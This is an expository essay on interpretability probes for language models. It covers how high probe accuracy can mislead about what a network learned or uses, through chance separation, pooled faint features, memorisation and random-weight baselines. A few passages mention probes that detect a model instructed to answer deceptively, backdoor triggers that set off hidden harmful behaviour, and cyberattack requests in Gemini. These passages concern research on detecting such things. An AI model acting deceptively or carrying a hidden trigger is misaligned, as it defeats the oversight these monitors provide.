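# False positives in supervised probes, and what categories discovered without labels can show instead

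## What is a probe, and what counts as a false positive?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they carry. For example, if the network's own task is to predict words in a text, a probe might use its activations to predict whether a given word is a noun. Many researchers have read a high probe score as a sign that the network learned the property by itself.

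The first probing studies probably date from 2015, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method. The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Probes have since become one of the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). They take little compute and are easy to run, but it is harder to tell what a high score shows about the network, and researchers have argued about this for most of the method's history.

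### From a sentence to a score

Language models split text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turn every token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then updates every vector using information from the surrounding text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "bat", whose vector may start with features of both sports and animals and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. The vector that a layer computes for a word is the word's representation at that layer, and the network that computes it is the encoder.

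Part of speech is a convenient property to probe for, because linguists have tagged a great deal of text by hand. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) gives an example from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of tagged text: "Soon she was running the office". The tags are, in order, adverb, pronoun, past-tense verb, -ing verb, determiner and singular noun. Some tags depend on context; "running", for example, could be a noun in another sentence.

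To probe an encoder for part of speech, a researcher runs the tagged sentences through it and saves the representation of every word. The researcher then trains the probe to predict each word's tag from its representation, while the encoder stays frozen, meaning its weights do not change. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on held-out sentences, which were not used to train the probe, and reports the share of words it tags correctly.

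Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this with ELMo, a language encoder from 2018, using 39,832 training sentences and 45 tags. Their linear probe computes

softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

where *h* is the representation of the word. The matrix *A* has one row of weights for each tag. Each row multiplies the numbers in *h* by its weights and adds up the results, which gives a score for that tag; *b* shifts the scores, and the softmax function turns all 45 of them into probabilities. Their small neural-network probe puts a hidden layer in between:

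softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*))

Here *g* replaces negative values with zero, so the probe can respond to combinations of numbers that a single weighted sum would miss. The formula leaves out the shift terms. The linear probe got 97.2 percent of the held-out tags right, and the probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3 percent.

The two probes score almost the same, but for a vector of 1,000 numbers, the linear probe has about 45,000 adjustable weights and the other has more than a million. Both are supervised, meaning they train on the right answers, and both can use anything in the vector that helps them predict those answers.

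A score also needs a comparison. Belinkov gives the example of an imaginary result of 87.8, which can't be called high or low without one. The crudest comparison is the score from always guessing the most common label. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) probed BERT, another language encoder from 2018, and reached 89.5 percent on fine-grained part of speech, where guessing this way scores 13.2 percent. Its probe for named entities (people, places, organisations and so on) scored higher, at 93.5 percent, but guessing scores 86.1 percent on that task.

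### Four claims that rest on one number

Researchers use a high probe score to support at least four different claims about a property:

- It is decodable. A certain type of probe, with certain training data, can predict the property from representations of new text.
- The encoder learned it. Training put the information into the representations, or put it into a more usable form.
- It is salient, i.e. prominent enough in the representations that a method could find it without labels that point to it.
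- The encoder uses it. The property makes a difference to what the network outputs.

A probing experiment directly measures only decodability. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanies Hewitt and Liang's paper, describes how researchers start with one hypothesis and test another. They start with the hypothesis that the network developed a notion of the property without supervision and encodes it to do its own task better. A probe doesn't test how the network learned the property or whether it uses it. Instead, researchers test whether a given family of functions, trained in a given way, can use features of the representations to predict the property on held-out examples better than a baseline does. Belinkov found similar looseness across the literature. Researchers took good scores to show the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without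 defining these terms, and sometimes took the scores to explain how the network does its task.

A linear probe can predict part-of-speech tags well even when the encoder represents only which word is present. For example, an encoder could give each English word a vector with one slot per word in the vocabulary. The vector for "office" would have a 1 in the slot for "office" and a 0 everywhere else. A linear probe trained on tagged sentences would learn the tag that each word carried most often. Because most English words carry the same tag most of the time, the probe would also do well on held-out text.

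So a researcher can correctly report that part of speech is decodable from the codebook. But the codebook was never trained, so it cannot have learned anything. Its words are all exactly the same distance from each other, so the nouns form no cluster and cannot be picked out from the vectors alone. The codebook also has no output that part of speech could influence. The same score is therefore a true positive for the claim that part of speech is decodable, but a false positive for claims that the codebook learned it, groups words by it, or uses it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* gives the example of a camera. Training a classifier on a camera's pictures is no reason to say that the camera learned to classify.

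A codebook is an extreme case, but an actual network with random weights came within about 3 percentage points of Zhang and Bowman's best trained network on part-of-speech tagging.

### Decodable, but not learned from the task, or not used

A probe can also detect a property that a trained network doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still predicted tense from one of these networks with 82.8 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. Accuracy was 82.9 percent for a network of the same design trained on an equal amount of text with mixed tenses.

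Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same design on the ordinary version of the task, accuracy on tense was 82.5 percent with pretrained vectors and 61.4 percent with random ones. Whether the encoder "learned tense" therefore depends on which training is meant. The claim is mostly false if it refers only to training on the inference task, and more or less true if it includes the earlier training of the word vectors.

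One way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to remove that information and measure how the model's performance changes. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe on BERT's final representations, removed from every vector the directions that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no new linear probe could do noticeably better than guessing. Then they had BERT predict words from what was left. Their probe could tell with 85.1 percent accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59.3 percent for guessing. Removing that information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Removing fine-grained part of speech lowered it from 94.1 to 12.3 percent. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the drop in word prediction accuracy.

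The procedure removed 585 directions to erase part of speech, but removing 585 random directions alone lowered BERT's word prediction accuracy to 56.5 percent. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with two methods that remove only one direction per tag. Accuracy fell to 65.4 percent with one and 71.0 percent with the other, while removing the same number of random directions barely lowered it. BERT therefore seems to use part of speech, but much less than the first experiment suggested.

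They did not repeat the test for phrase boundaries, which BERT may use more than the result suggests. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged performance does not prove that information is unused, since a network may store it redundantly or have another route to the same answer. Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT had processed phrase boundaries at an earlier layer. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing information about where phrases end lowered performance by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. The fairest reading is probably that BERT hardly uses phrase boundaries at this stage.

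The same gap appears in a larger and newer model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth on Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model that was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, an unsupervised model that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Removing 23 features that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's answer flipped 10.5 percent of the answers, on average over five runs. Removing 23 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 5.9 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. So the features that matter most to a probe can matter less to the model, though here they still affected its answers.

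### Specificity and power

A false positive here is a result that leads someone to make a false claim about the encoder. Whether a score counts as a false positive depends on the claim, so "the probe gave a false positive" means little unless the claim is specified.

"False positive" also has a more everyday sense. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, where a false positive is a harmless request that the probe flags. A probe can make very few of these mistakes about inputs while its success still misleads people about the network.

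Specificity and power measure the two kinds of error a test can make. Specificity is the share of absent properties that the test reports as absent, and power is the share of present properties that it finds. If an encoder lacks 100 properties and a test reports 5 of them as present, the test's specificity is 95 percent. If the encoder has 100 other properties and the test finds 30, its power is 30 percent. A test that never reports anything has perfect specificity and no power, so judging a test requires both figures.

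Supervised probes tend to have high power. Given labels, a long vector and plenty of training text, they can detect a property from slight traces. They can still miss one. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on the questions it is tested on, treats a low linear score as weak evidence of absence, because the property may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. But specificity is the larger worry, at least when the claim is that the encoder learned the property or that the property is salient. Specificity is hard to measure because there is no ground truth for what a real encoder has learned.

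### The claim about discovered categories

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) write in *Asking without Telling* that supervised probes agree closely with existing annotations but can also return false positives, because a classifier with a large feature space can fit weak patterns. They cite Zhang and Bowman for this, along with Voita and Titov (2020), who proposed judging a probe by its complexity as well as its accuracy.

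Their alternative withholds the detailed labels. The probe is trained only to answer a yes/no question, such as whether a phrase names an entity, but has to sort the "yes" cases into groups of its own. Michael and colleagues then compare these discovered categories with known ones from an existing human scheme, such as PERSON or DATE. They take a match as strong evidence that the concept, or something close to it, is a salient feature of the representations, since the probe had no label for the category and had to form it more or less unaided.

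They describe the test as high in specificity and low in power. A match should therefore be strong evidence of structure, and a missing match only weak evidence against it, since the method can overlook structure that is there. They base both descriptions on an argument about how the method works, not on error counts from encoders whose contents they already knew.

The claim is about salience, so the contrast with supervised probes is less direct than it first appears. A supervised probe's high accuracy at identifying persons may correctly show that the category is decodable. The error, if there is one, is to conclude from that accuracy that the category stands out in the representations.

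The paper's evidence comes from ELMo and BERT. ELMo is a pair of two-layer recurrent networks, one reading text forwards and one backwards, each trained to predict the next word in its direction. The BERT model in the paper has 24 layers and was trained on about 2.3 billion tokens, mainly by filling in hidden words. Researchers now use probes on far larger language models, often for other purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector for models in which a trigger sets off a hidden harmful behaviour. The detector ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones more than 99 percent of the time. Work by Kramár and colleagues contributed to probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

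For a detector, decodability is mostly enough, provided it holds when the inputs change. This was the hard part for Gemini, where probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Someone who infers from such a probe that the model has learned what deception is, or that a "deception" direction produces its answers, is making a stronger claim. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) grants that linear probes work well on these models, but advises against inferring that the network itself computes with a concept as a direction just because the concept is easy to read out.

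## How do many weak patterns add up to a high probe score?

A probe can score well in at least three ways on a property that is faint in the representations or missing from them. It can split the training examples by luck, because it has so many numbers to combine (chance separation). It can add up many small but real differences between the classes (pooling). Or it can identify individual words from their representations and assign each the label it had in training (memorisation). Testing on held-out data, the standard precaution against overfitting, reliably exposes only chance separation.

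Michael and colleagues warn about probes that fit weak patterns in large feature spaces. They could mean chance separation or pooling, which behave very differently as the training set grows.

### Chance separation

Suppose a researcher labels every example "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. The labels have nothing to do with the encoder, yet a linear probe may still reproduce all of them. How often it can do so depends on the number of examples, *n*, and the number of features, *d*, where a feature is one of the numbers in the representation. The usual reference for the answer is a 1965 paper by Thomas Cover, though an earlier report for the US Air Force, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), already contains it and credits several other people with proofs. There are 2ⁿ ways to label the examples, and the number that a linear rule can reproduce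 without error is

*C*(*n*, *d*) = 2 × Σ (*n* − 1 choose *k*), summed over *k* from 0 to *d* − 1.

The count applies when the boundary between "yes" and "no" passes through the origin and the examples are in general position, meaning that in any group of *d* or fewer, none is a weighted sum of the others.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one example at a time. Take a labelling of the first *n* examples that some boundary separates. A new example can always join at least one side. It can join either side if one of the separating boundaries runs through it, because a tiny tilt then puts it on whichever side is wanted. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for *C*(*n*, *d* − 1) of the labellings. Therefore

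*C*(*n* + 1, *d*) = *C*(*n*, *d*) + *C*(*n*, *d* − 1),

and working back to a single example gives the formula. With two features and four examples, the count is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings.

Dividing the count by 2ⁿ gives the probability that a linear rule can reproduce random labels, which equals the probability of getting at most *d* − 1 heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This probability is 100 percent when there are no more examples than features, and exactly 50 percent at *n* = 2*d*. The drop around that point is steep for long vectors. With 1,000 features, a linear rule fails on about one random labelling in a million at 1,800 examples, on half of them at 2,000, and on all but about one in 100,000 at 2,200. Cover therefore proposed 2*d* as the natural capacity of a linear rule, or two examples per adjustable weight.

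Probes on current models can easily have fewer training examples than this threshold. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies whether a language model's written reasoning affects its answers, used 2,000 examples, each with 10,752 features from the joined vectors of three tokens. With that many features, a linear probe could fit any labels if the examples were in general position. Before training the probe, the study reduced the features to 128, keeping the directions in which the examples varied most. This lowered the probe's capacity to about 256 examples, far below the roughly 1,600 in each training set.

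The raw number of features can exaggerate the danger. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that general position usually fails when data have a simpler structure than the length of their vectors suggests. They show that the capacity is then twice the number of dimensions the data span or, if the data fall into several pieces, twice the smallest number that any piece spans. Vectors from three tokens of the same text probably share much of their information, so 10,752 features may give a probe much less capacity than 10,752 independent ones would.

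Held-out data can show that a probe separated its training examples by chance. If two labels are assigned at random with equal odds, nothing the probe learned in training helps it predict the labels of new examples, so its expected accuracy is 50 percent. *To See or To Please* (2026) ran this check on three models that process both images and text. It gave random labels to 1,000 internal states from each model and trained the same kind of probe on every layer. Average held-out accuracy was about 48 percent for each model, and no layer exceeded 53 percent. On real labels, which marked whether the model had received the image normally or in a "blind" condition, accuracy peaked at 99 percent or more.

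With very few examples, researchers can combine a held-out test with the capacity bound. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) reports a ten-neuron probe that had to recognise 48 questions of one type. Its final layer can fit every possible labelling of at most 11 points, so that layer alone could not have fitted 48 questions by luck. But the bound leaves out the probe's earlier layer, which also learned from the data. The stronger evidence comes from leaving each question out of training and then testing the probe on it. The probe recognised 29 of the 48 questions, or 60 percent, compared with 37 percent for a probe with no information about the missing question.

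### Pooling faint differences

Pooling uses differences that also exist in new data. The following example uses made-up numbers and some convenient assumptions. Two classes are equally common, and their averages differ by 0.1 standard deviations on each of 1,000 features. Within a class, the features are independent of one another, and each follows a normal distribution with the same spread.

Any single feature gives an accuracy of only 52 percent. The best threshold is halfway between the two averages, 0.05 standard deviations from each, so the accuracy is Φ(0.05), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its average.

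Now add up all the features, after flipping signs where necessary so that every difference points the same way. The 1,000 differences of 0.1 add up to 100. The random variation partly cancels out, so its standard deviation grows only to √1,000, or about 31.6. The class averages are now 3.16 standard deviations apart, and the accuracy of the best linear rule is

Φ(0.1 × √1,000 / 2) = Φ(1.58) ≈ 94 percent.

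A single feature on which the classes differ by 3.16 standard deviations would give the same accuracy. A score of 94 percent could therefore come from one feature that differs clearly between the classes or from 1,000 features that barely differ. Accuracy rises with the number of weak features, and the best rule would reach 99.9 percent with 3,584 of them, the length of one token's vector in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*.

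*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) uses the same kind of model for probes that detect social bias. It measures success by AUC, the probability that a random example from one class scores higher than a random example from the other. If the classes are *s* standard deviations apart along the best direction, the highest possible AUC is Φ(*s*/√2), which is about 0.99 in the example above. Hai and Li measured values of *s* from about 8 to 40 in six open-weight language models, using text that explicitly mentions a demographic group. AUC is practically 1 across that range, so it doesn't reflect even large differences in separation.

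### Learning the faint differences from examples

The 94 percent figure is for a probe whose weights have the correct sign for every feature. A real probe has to estimate those signs from training examples. A simple probe can do this by averaging the *n*/2 training examples of each class, using the differences between the two averages as its weights, and setting its threshold halfway between the scores of the two averages.

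Each weight is then the true difference of 0.1 plus an estimation error with variance 4/*n*, half of it from each average. For a new example, the true parts of the weights contribute a margin of 1,000 × 0.1² / 2 = 5 in the right direction. The random variation in its score has a standard deviation equal to the length of the weight vector, which is about √(10 + 4,000/*n*). The accuracy on new examples is therefore roughly

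Φ(5 / √(10 + 4,000/*n*)).

This is a special case of a theorem in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008), a paper on problems such as classifying tumours from thousands of genes. The same reasoning gives the accuracy on the training examples, which is higher because each one helped set the weights. Setting the true differences to zero gives the corresponding figures for random labels.

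| Training examples | Random labels, training accuracy | Random labels, held-out accuracy | Faint differences, training accuracy | Faint differences, held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% | almost 100% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 50% | 97% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 50% | 95% | 94% |

With 100 examples, training accuracy is nearly identical for random labels and faint differences, and only the held-out score separates them. As the training set grows, the accuracy on random labels falls towards 50 percent, while the held-out accuracy on faint differences rises towards its limit of 94. (The simple probe is also not the best at fitting noise. By Cover's count, some linear rule could fit all 1,000 random labels in the second row.)

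A held-out score of 94 percent will therefore replicate, even though no individual feature does better than 52 percent.

How much a probe gains from selecting features depends on how the signal is spread among them. Fan and Fan simulated 4,500 features, of which about 90 differed between the classes, many of them weakly, with 30 training examples per class. Using every feature gave an error rate of 25.2 percent, because the useless ones added noise. Using only the features that differed most clearly in the training data reduced the error to 1.3 percent at best. Selection can't help this way in the 1,000-feature illustration, because all the features are equally faint. Ten of them reach 56 percent accuracy, and a hundred reach 69 percent.

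The illustration's high score depends heavily on the assumption that features are independent. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.01, with features varying together in the same direction as the class differences, the random variation would cancel much less, and the best linear rule's accuracy would fall from 94 percent to about 68. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) similarly finds that, in the case it analyses, the lowest possible error of classifiers that treat features as independent rises with correlation. Correlations can also help if they let the probe subtract noise that several features share. The illustration shows that pooling can produce a high score, but features in a neural network are certainly not all independent, so the size of the effect in a real encoder has to be measured.

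### Looking for pooling in real probes

Hewitt and Liang report what seems to be a small example of pooling. Their part-of-speech probe with a hidden layer often tagged singular proper nouns as plural when they ended in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." A linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspect that the larger probe separately detected signs that a word was plural and signs that it was a proper noun, then combined them into the wrong label. If so, the probe built a category that the encoder may not have represented as one thing.

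Limiting the number of features a probe may use is a more systematic test. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) varied this number for probes on several representations. Probes on the residual stream, the vector that a model passes from layer to layer, needed the most features before their accuracy levelled off. This fits with information being spread out, though the result depends on which axes the researcher uses. Rotating the axes in the illustration could turn 1,000 faint features into one strong feature and 999 useless ones. An encoder's dedicated representation of a property might therefore be a small shift in a thousand numbers at once.

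Two other tests are harder to interpret as measures of pooling. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared a probe on 1,024 features with single directions, including the difference between class averages, at telling reasoning tasks from factual recall. The best single directions matched the full probe to four decimal places on 400 examples. The paper takes this as evidence against an encoding spread over several weakly correlated directions, which seems too strong, at least if the concern is many faint features. A linear probe for two classes always combines its features into one direction. In the illustration, the best possible direction is the difference between the class averages, which would match the full probe perfectly while pooling 1,000 faint differences.

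*Refit the Probe* (2026) instead removed directions from small language models until a probe could no longer find the target. For a parity task, which depends on whether a count is odd or even, removing an average of 140 directions from a 768-feature layer lowered probe accuracy from 98 to 54 percent, and some runs reached the limit of 256 directions before the probe failed. The paper attributes this to redundancy, which differs from pooling because each redundant copy of a property may be strong enough to read alone. In the illustration, removing only the direction along which the class averages differ would leave a linear probe with nothing to find.

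### Memorising which word it is

A probe can also score well by using the representation only to recognise the word, as with the codebook that has one slot per word. The probe then learns, in effect, a table of words and their tags, and all the part-of-speech information in that table comes from the human labels.

A held-out test usually splits the data by sentence, but the test sentences mostly contain words from training, so the table still works. Hewitt and Liang isolate this effect by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the tags are random, no encoder could have learned them. The highest achievable held-out accuracy is still the share of test words that occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. If 95 percent of the test words had occurred in training and a tenth of the guesses were right, a perfect table would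 score 95.5 percent. If a coin toss instead set the tag separately for each occurrence of a word, no probe could expect to beat 50 percent on held-out data.

Cover's count also explains how a linear probe can hold such a table. If a word has the same vector wherever it appears, *n* is the number of different words, however often each one occurs. With 1,000 features, a linear probe could usually fit any yes/no labels for almost 2,000 different words. Unlike a fit to coin tosses on separate examples, this fit would still predict labels in new text, because the same words recur with the same labels and a fairly small set of common words makes up a large part of most texts.

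Held-out data can reveal memorisation only if it leaves out the items that the probe could have memorised. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* put all examples built from the same base question in the same split, so the probe could not gain by recognising a question from training. A part-of-speech study could likewise test its probe only on words that never appeared in training. A probe that combines faint differences would still pass this test if those differences also hold for new words.

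### What happens with more training data

*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) argues that a probe's high accuracy on a large training set means the model's parameters contain significant information about the labels. It derives an upper limit on the probe's training accuracy when every label is an independent coin toss. As the number of examples grows, this limit approaches random guessing, because the probe can store only a limited number of bits.

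The first step is a valid argument against chance separation. The second is too strong, because independent coin tosses are only one alternative to a model that has learned the property. A word-to-tag table gives every occurrence of a word the same label, so a probe with limited storage can use it to fit a huge training set. The codebook would pass this test even though it has no trained parameters. The conclusion holds if "information about the labels" means only that the labels can be decoded.

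Chance separation was never a realistic explanation for many of the best-known probing experiments. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) uses part-of-speech data with 950,028 training words, while a linear rule on 1,000 features has a capacity of about 2,000 examples. Ordinary overfitting would also have produced a low held-out score. Adding data, the usual remedy for overfitting, makes pooling and memorisation worse, because more examples let a probe estimate faint differences more precisely and more text fills in more of the table it memorises.

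Voita and Titov argue that accuracy alone doesn't show how much data a probe needed to reach it, since a strong pattern becomes visible in a small sample and a weak one only in a large sample. For example, a probe given one feature with a difference of 3.16 standard deviations would need only about ten examples to reach the 94 percent accuracy that takes 10,000 examples with the illustration's thousand faint features. Reducing the training set can therefore help distinguish one strong pattern from many weak ones, though it may also hide a real pattern. Hewitt and Liang found that it limited memorisation in part-of-speech tagging with little loss of accuracy, but in finding which word each word depends on grammatically, accuracy on the real labels also dropped significantly.

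## Can a probe succeed on a network that has learned nothing?

A probe can do well on an untrained network if the probe has enough labelled text to learn from. Zhang and Bowman found this while studying which kind of training teaches a network the most syntax. They included a network with random weights as a baseline and were surprised by how close it came to their best trained one.

### Four kinds of training, and none

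Their encoders were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that reads text one word at a time. At each word, an LSTM computes a new vector from that word and the previous vector, which carries information about earlier words. Most of the encoders read each sentence in both directions and represented each word with 1,000 numbers that contained information from the words before and after it.

Zhang and Bowman trained encoders on four tasks:

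- language modelling, i.e. predicting the next word (or the previous one, when reading backwards)
- translation from English into German
- skip-thought, i.e. generating the sentence next to the one the encoder has read
- autoencoding, i.e. reproducing the sentence the encoder has read

Every task used training text from the same news collections, ranging from 1 million to 63 million sentences (at most 5 million for translation). The untrained encoder kept its random starting weights, which were between −0.1 and 0.1.

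Zhang and Bowman then froze each encoder and trained a probe with a 1,000-unit hidden layer on the representations from each encoder layer. The probes predicted either the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank or CCG supertags, which depend much more on context.

In Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), a word's supertag describes what the word can combine with. *Supertagging the Long Tail with Tree-Structured Decoding of Complex Categories* (2020) explains how to read one. The part to the right of a slash is what the word needs, and the part to the left is what the two form together. A forward slash means the missing part comes after the word, and a backslash means it comes before. In "Soon she was running the office", the word "the" has the supertag NP/N because it takes a noun (N) on its right and forms a noun phrase (NP).

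Supertags also divide verbs into different categories. In the examples from *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning* (2017), "smile" is S\NP because it needs only a subject on its left to form a sentence (S). "Build" is (S\NP)/NP because it also needs an object on its right.

The Treebank text has 1,327 different supertags. Choosing the right one for a word can require working out much of the sentence's structure. In "She saw the man with a telescope", the supertag of "with" depends on whether she or the man has the telescope. *Something Old, Something New* (2021) notes that this kind of ambiguity led researchers to describe supertagging as "almost parsing".

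### With many labels and with few

Zhang and Bowman trained their probes on all the labelled sentences, on 10 percent of them, and on 1 percent. The table gives the share of words that the probes tagged correctly. "Most frequent tag" is a baseline that gives each word the tag it had most often in the labelled data. "Word vectors" are an encoder's input vectors, before the LSTM has added any context. The language model is the bidirectional one trained on 63 million sentences.

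| Task and share of labels | Most frequent tag | Untrained, word vectors | Untrained, first layer | Language model, word vectors | Language model, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 90.2 | 93.7 | 90.6 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 88.3 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 89.7 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, 100% | 71.6 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 72.0 | 93.1 |
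| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 70.7 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 59.3 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 83.9 |

With all the labels, the untrained encoder's word vectors did about as well as the baseline. These vectors are random, so they work like the codebook with one slot per word.

The first LSTM layer, whose weights were also random, then added 3.5 points on part of speech and almost 14 on supertags by mixing in the neighbouring words. Even with random weights, an LSTM tends to turn different word sequences into different vectors, which a probe can learn to tell apart. Engineers had used this property for years in "reservoir computing", where they leave a recurrent network's weights random and train only a classifier on top. They have applied it to speech recognition and time-series prediction.

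The language model beats the most-frequent-tag baseline by 7.0 points on part of speech and 21.5 on supertags. The untrained encoder also beats the baseline, by 3.8 and 13.8 points, so 54 percent of the model's lead on part of speech and 64 percent on supertags needed no training. Comparing the model only with the baseline would therefore overstate the effect of training. That effect is still substantial, though. On part of speech, going from 93.7 to 96.9 percent removes about half of the remaining errors.

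Some trained encoders scored lower than the untrained one. The best autoencoder reached 93.1 percent on part of speech. With all the labels available, a forward-only language model trained on 63 million sentences reached 84.9 percent on supertags, slightly below the untrained encoder. This is probably because many supertags depend on words to the right, which the untrained encoder could read and the forward-only model could not.

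With only 1 percent of the labels, or a few hundred sentences, the untrained encoder's first layer fell to 74.5 percent on part of speech, well below the baseline, while the language model still scored 94.8 percent. The forward-only language model also regained its lead on supertags, with 76.2 percent against 60.9.

Context lowered the probe's score on the untrained encoder. The encoder's first layer scored 4.6 points lower than its word vectors, whereas the language model's best layer scored 5.1 points higher than its word vectors. A probe that relies on particular combinations of words needs to have seen them in training, and they recur far less often than single words.

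About half of the 20-point gap between the two encoders was present in their word vectors, which scored 89.7 and 79.1 percent. When the probe was trained on all the labels, the same vectors differed by only 0.4 points. Language modelling tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, which would help a probe tag words that are missing from its few hundred training sentences. This advantage hardly matters with abundant labels, because the probe has seen most of the words in training.

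A high score from a probe trained on all the labels is therefore weak evidence that an encoder learned part of speech. The evidence is much stronger if the probe was trained on very few labels. Description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the representations, captures this dependence on the amount of data in a single measure.

### Predicting the neighbours

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained encoder was identifying the neighbouring words and memorising which tags went with which combinations. To test this, they trained new probes to take the representation of one word and name another word a fixed distance away. For example, a probe trained to name the word two places back should answer "I" when given the representation of "NLP" in "I love NLP". They limited the answers to about 1,000 words that each occurred between 100 and 1,000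 times in the text.

The untrained encoders beat every trained one on this task. Their outputs therefore contained the information that memorisation requires, in a form that was easier to read than in the trained encoders' outputs. A plausible explanation is that training leads an encoder to discard details that do not help with the task it is trained on.

The result also counts against the idea that trained encoders do well on tagging for the same reason. If their scores came only from the identities of neighbouring words, they should have done worse than the untrained encoder, since those identities were harder to read from them, but they did better. Zhang and Bowman concluded that trained encoders capture real syntactic features beyond word identity. The results with few labels also support this conclusion, and I think both results together make it convincing.

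The evidence for memorisation itself is less direct. The neighbouring-word test shows that a probe could have used the neighbours, but Zhang and Bowman did not check how it used them. "Memorise" may also be too narrow a word. A probe with a hidden layer could learn from the labels that a word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective, and apply this to combinations that were not in its training data. It would then be a small part-of-speech tagger. Either way, the probe gets its information about tags from the labels, not from the encoder.

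A difference between layers can come from the architecture alone, even when it looks like a finding about what each layer learned. Earlier work on translation models had found that part of speech is easier to read from the first layer than from the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same in their untrained encoders, which had random weights. The first layer scored 93.7 percent and the second 90.5. The second layer was generally better for predicting distant neighbours, and this was especially clear in the untrained encoders.

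### Does this show that probes fit weak patterns?

Michael and colleagues cite these experiments when they warn that weak patterns in large feature spaces can produce false positives. The experiments clearly support the part about false positives, if a false positive means wrongly concluding that training taught the encoder about syntax. A researcher who saw only the 93.7 percent could easily have drawn that conclusion about a network with random weights.

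Zhang and Bowman's experiments give much less support to the idea that a probe succeeds by combining many weak patterns. Nothing in the experiments shows a probe doing this. Zhang and Bowman instead propose memorisation, which relies on the identities of words, and these were easier to read from the untrained encoders than from any others. They also did not vary the size of the probe or compare longer vectors with shorter ones, which would have helped test whether a large feature space was responsible.

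The phrase fits better if a "weak" pattern means one that takes many labels to find, because the untrained encoder's scores depended heavily on the number of labels. Elsewhere in their paper, Michael and colleagues cite Zhang and Bowman for the narrower points that a powerful probe with enough data may be insensitive to differences between encoders, and that using a smaller training set is one way to control for this. Both points are close to what the experiments found.

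### The dead salmon test

In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* reported a cluster of "active" points in its brain cavity. A typical scan covers about 130,000 points, so at the study's threshold of one in a thousand, around 130 would pass by chance. Once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no active points remained.

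In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) use "dead salmon" for plausible findings about networks with random weights. In one example, a BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple probe could predict better than chance whether held-out sentences were positive or negative.

The analogy is imperfect because an untrained network's representations contain information about the text they are computed from, whereas the salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs. The salmon's "activity" was noise, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons removed it. That correction would not remove a probe's success on an untrained network, which can be repeatable. Méloux and colleagues agree that the problem in AI is deeper than the salmon's, but their reason is that many different explanations can fit the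 same observations.

Their remedy turns the comparison with an untrained network into a statistical test. A researcher trains a probe on the real network and records its score. The researcher then randomises the network's weights *B* times, trains a new probe on each random version and counts how many of them score at least as high as the real network. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + the count) / (*B* + 1).

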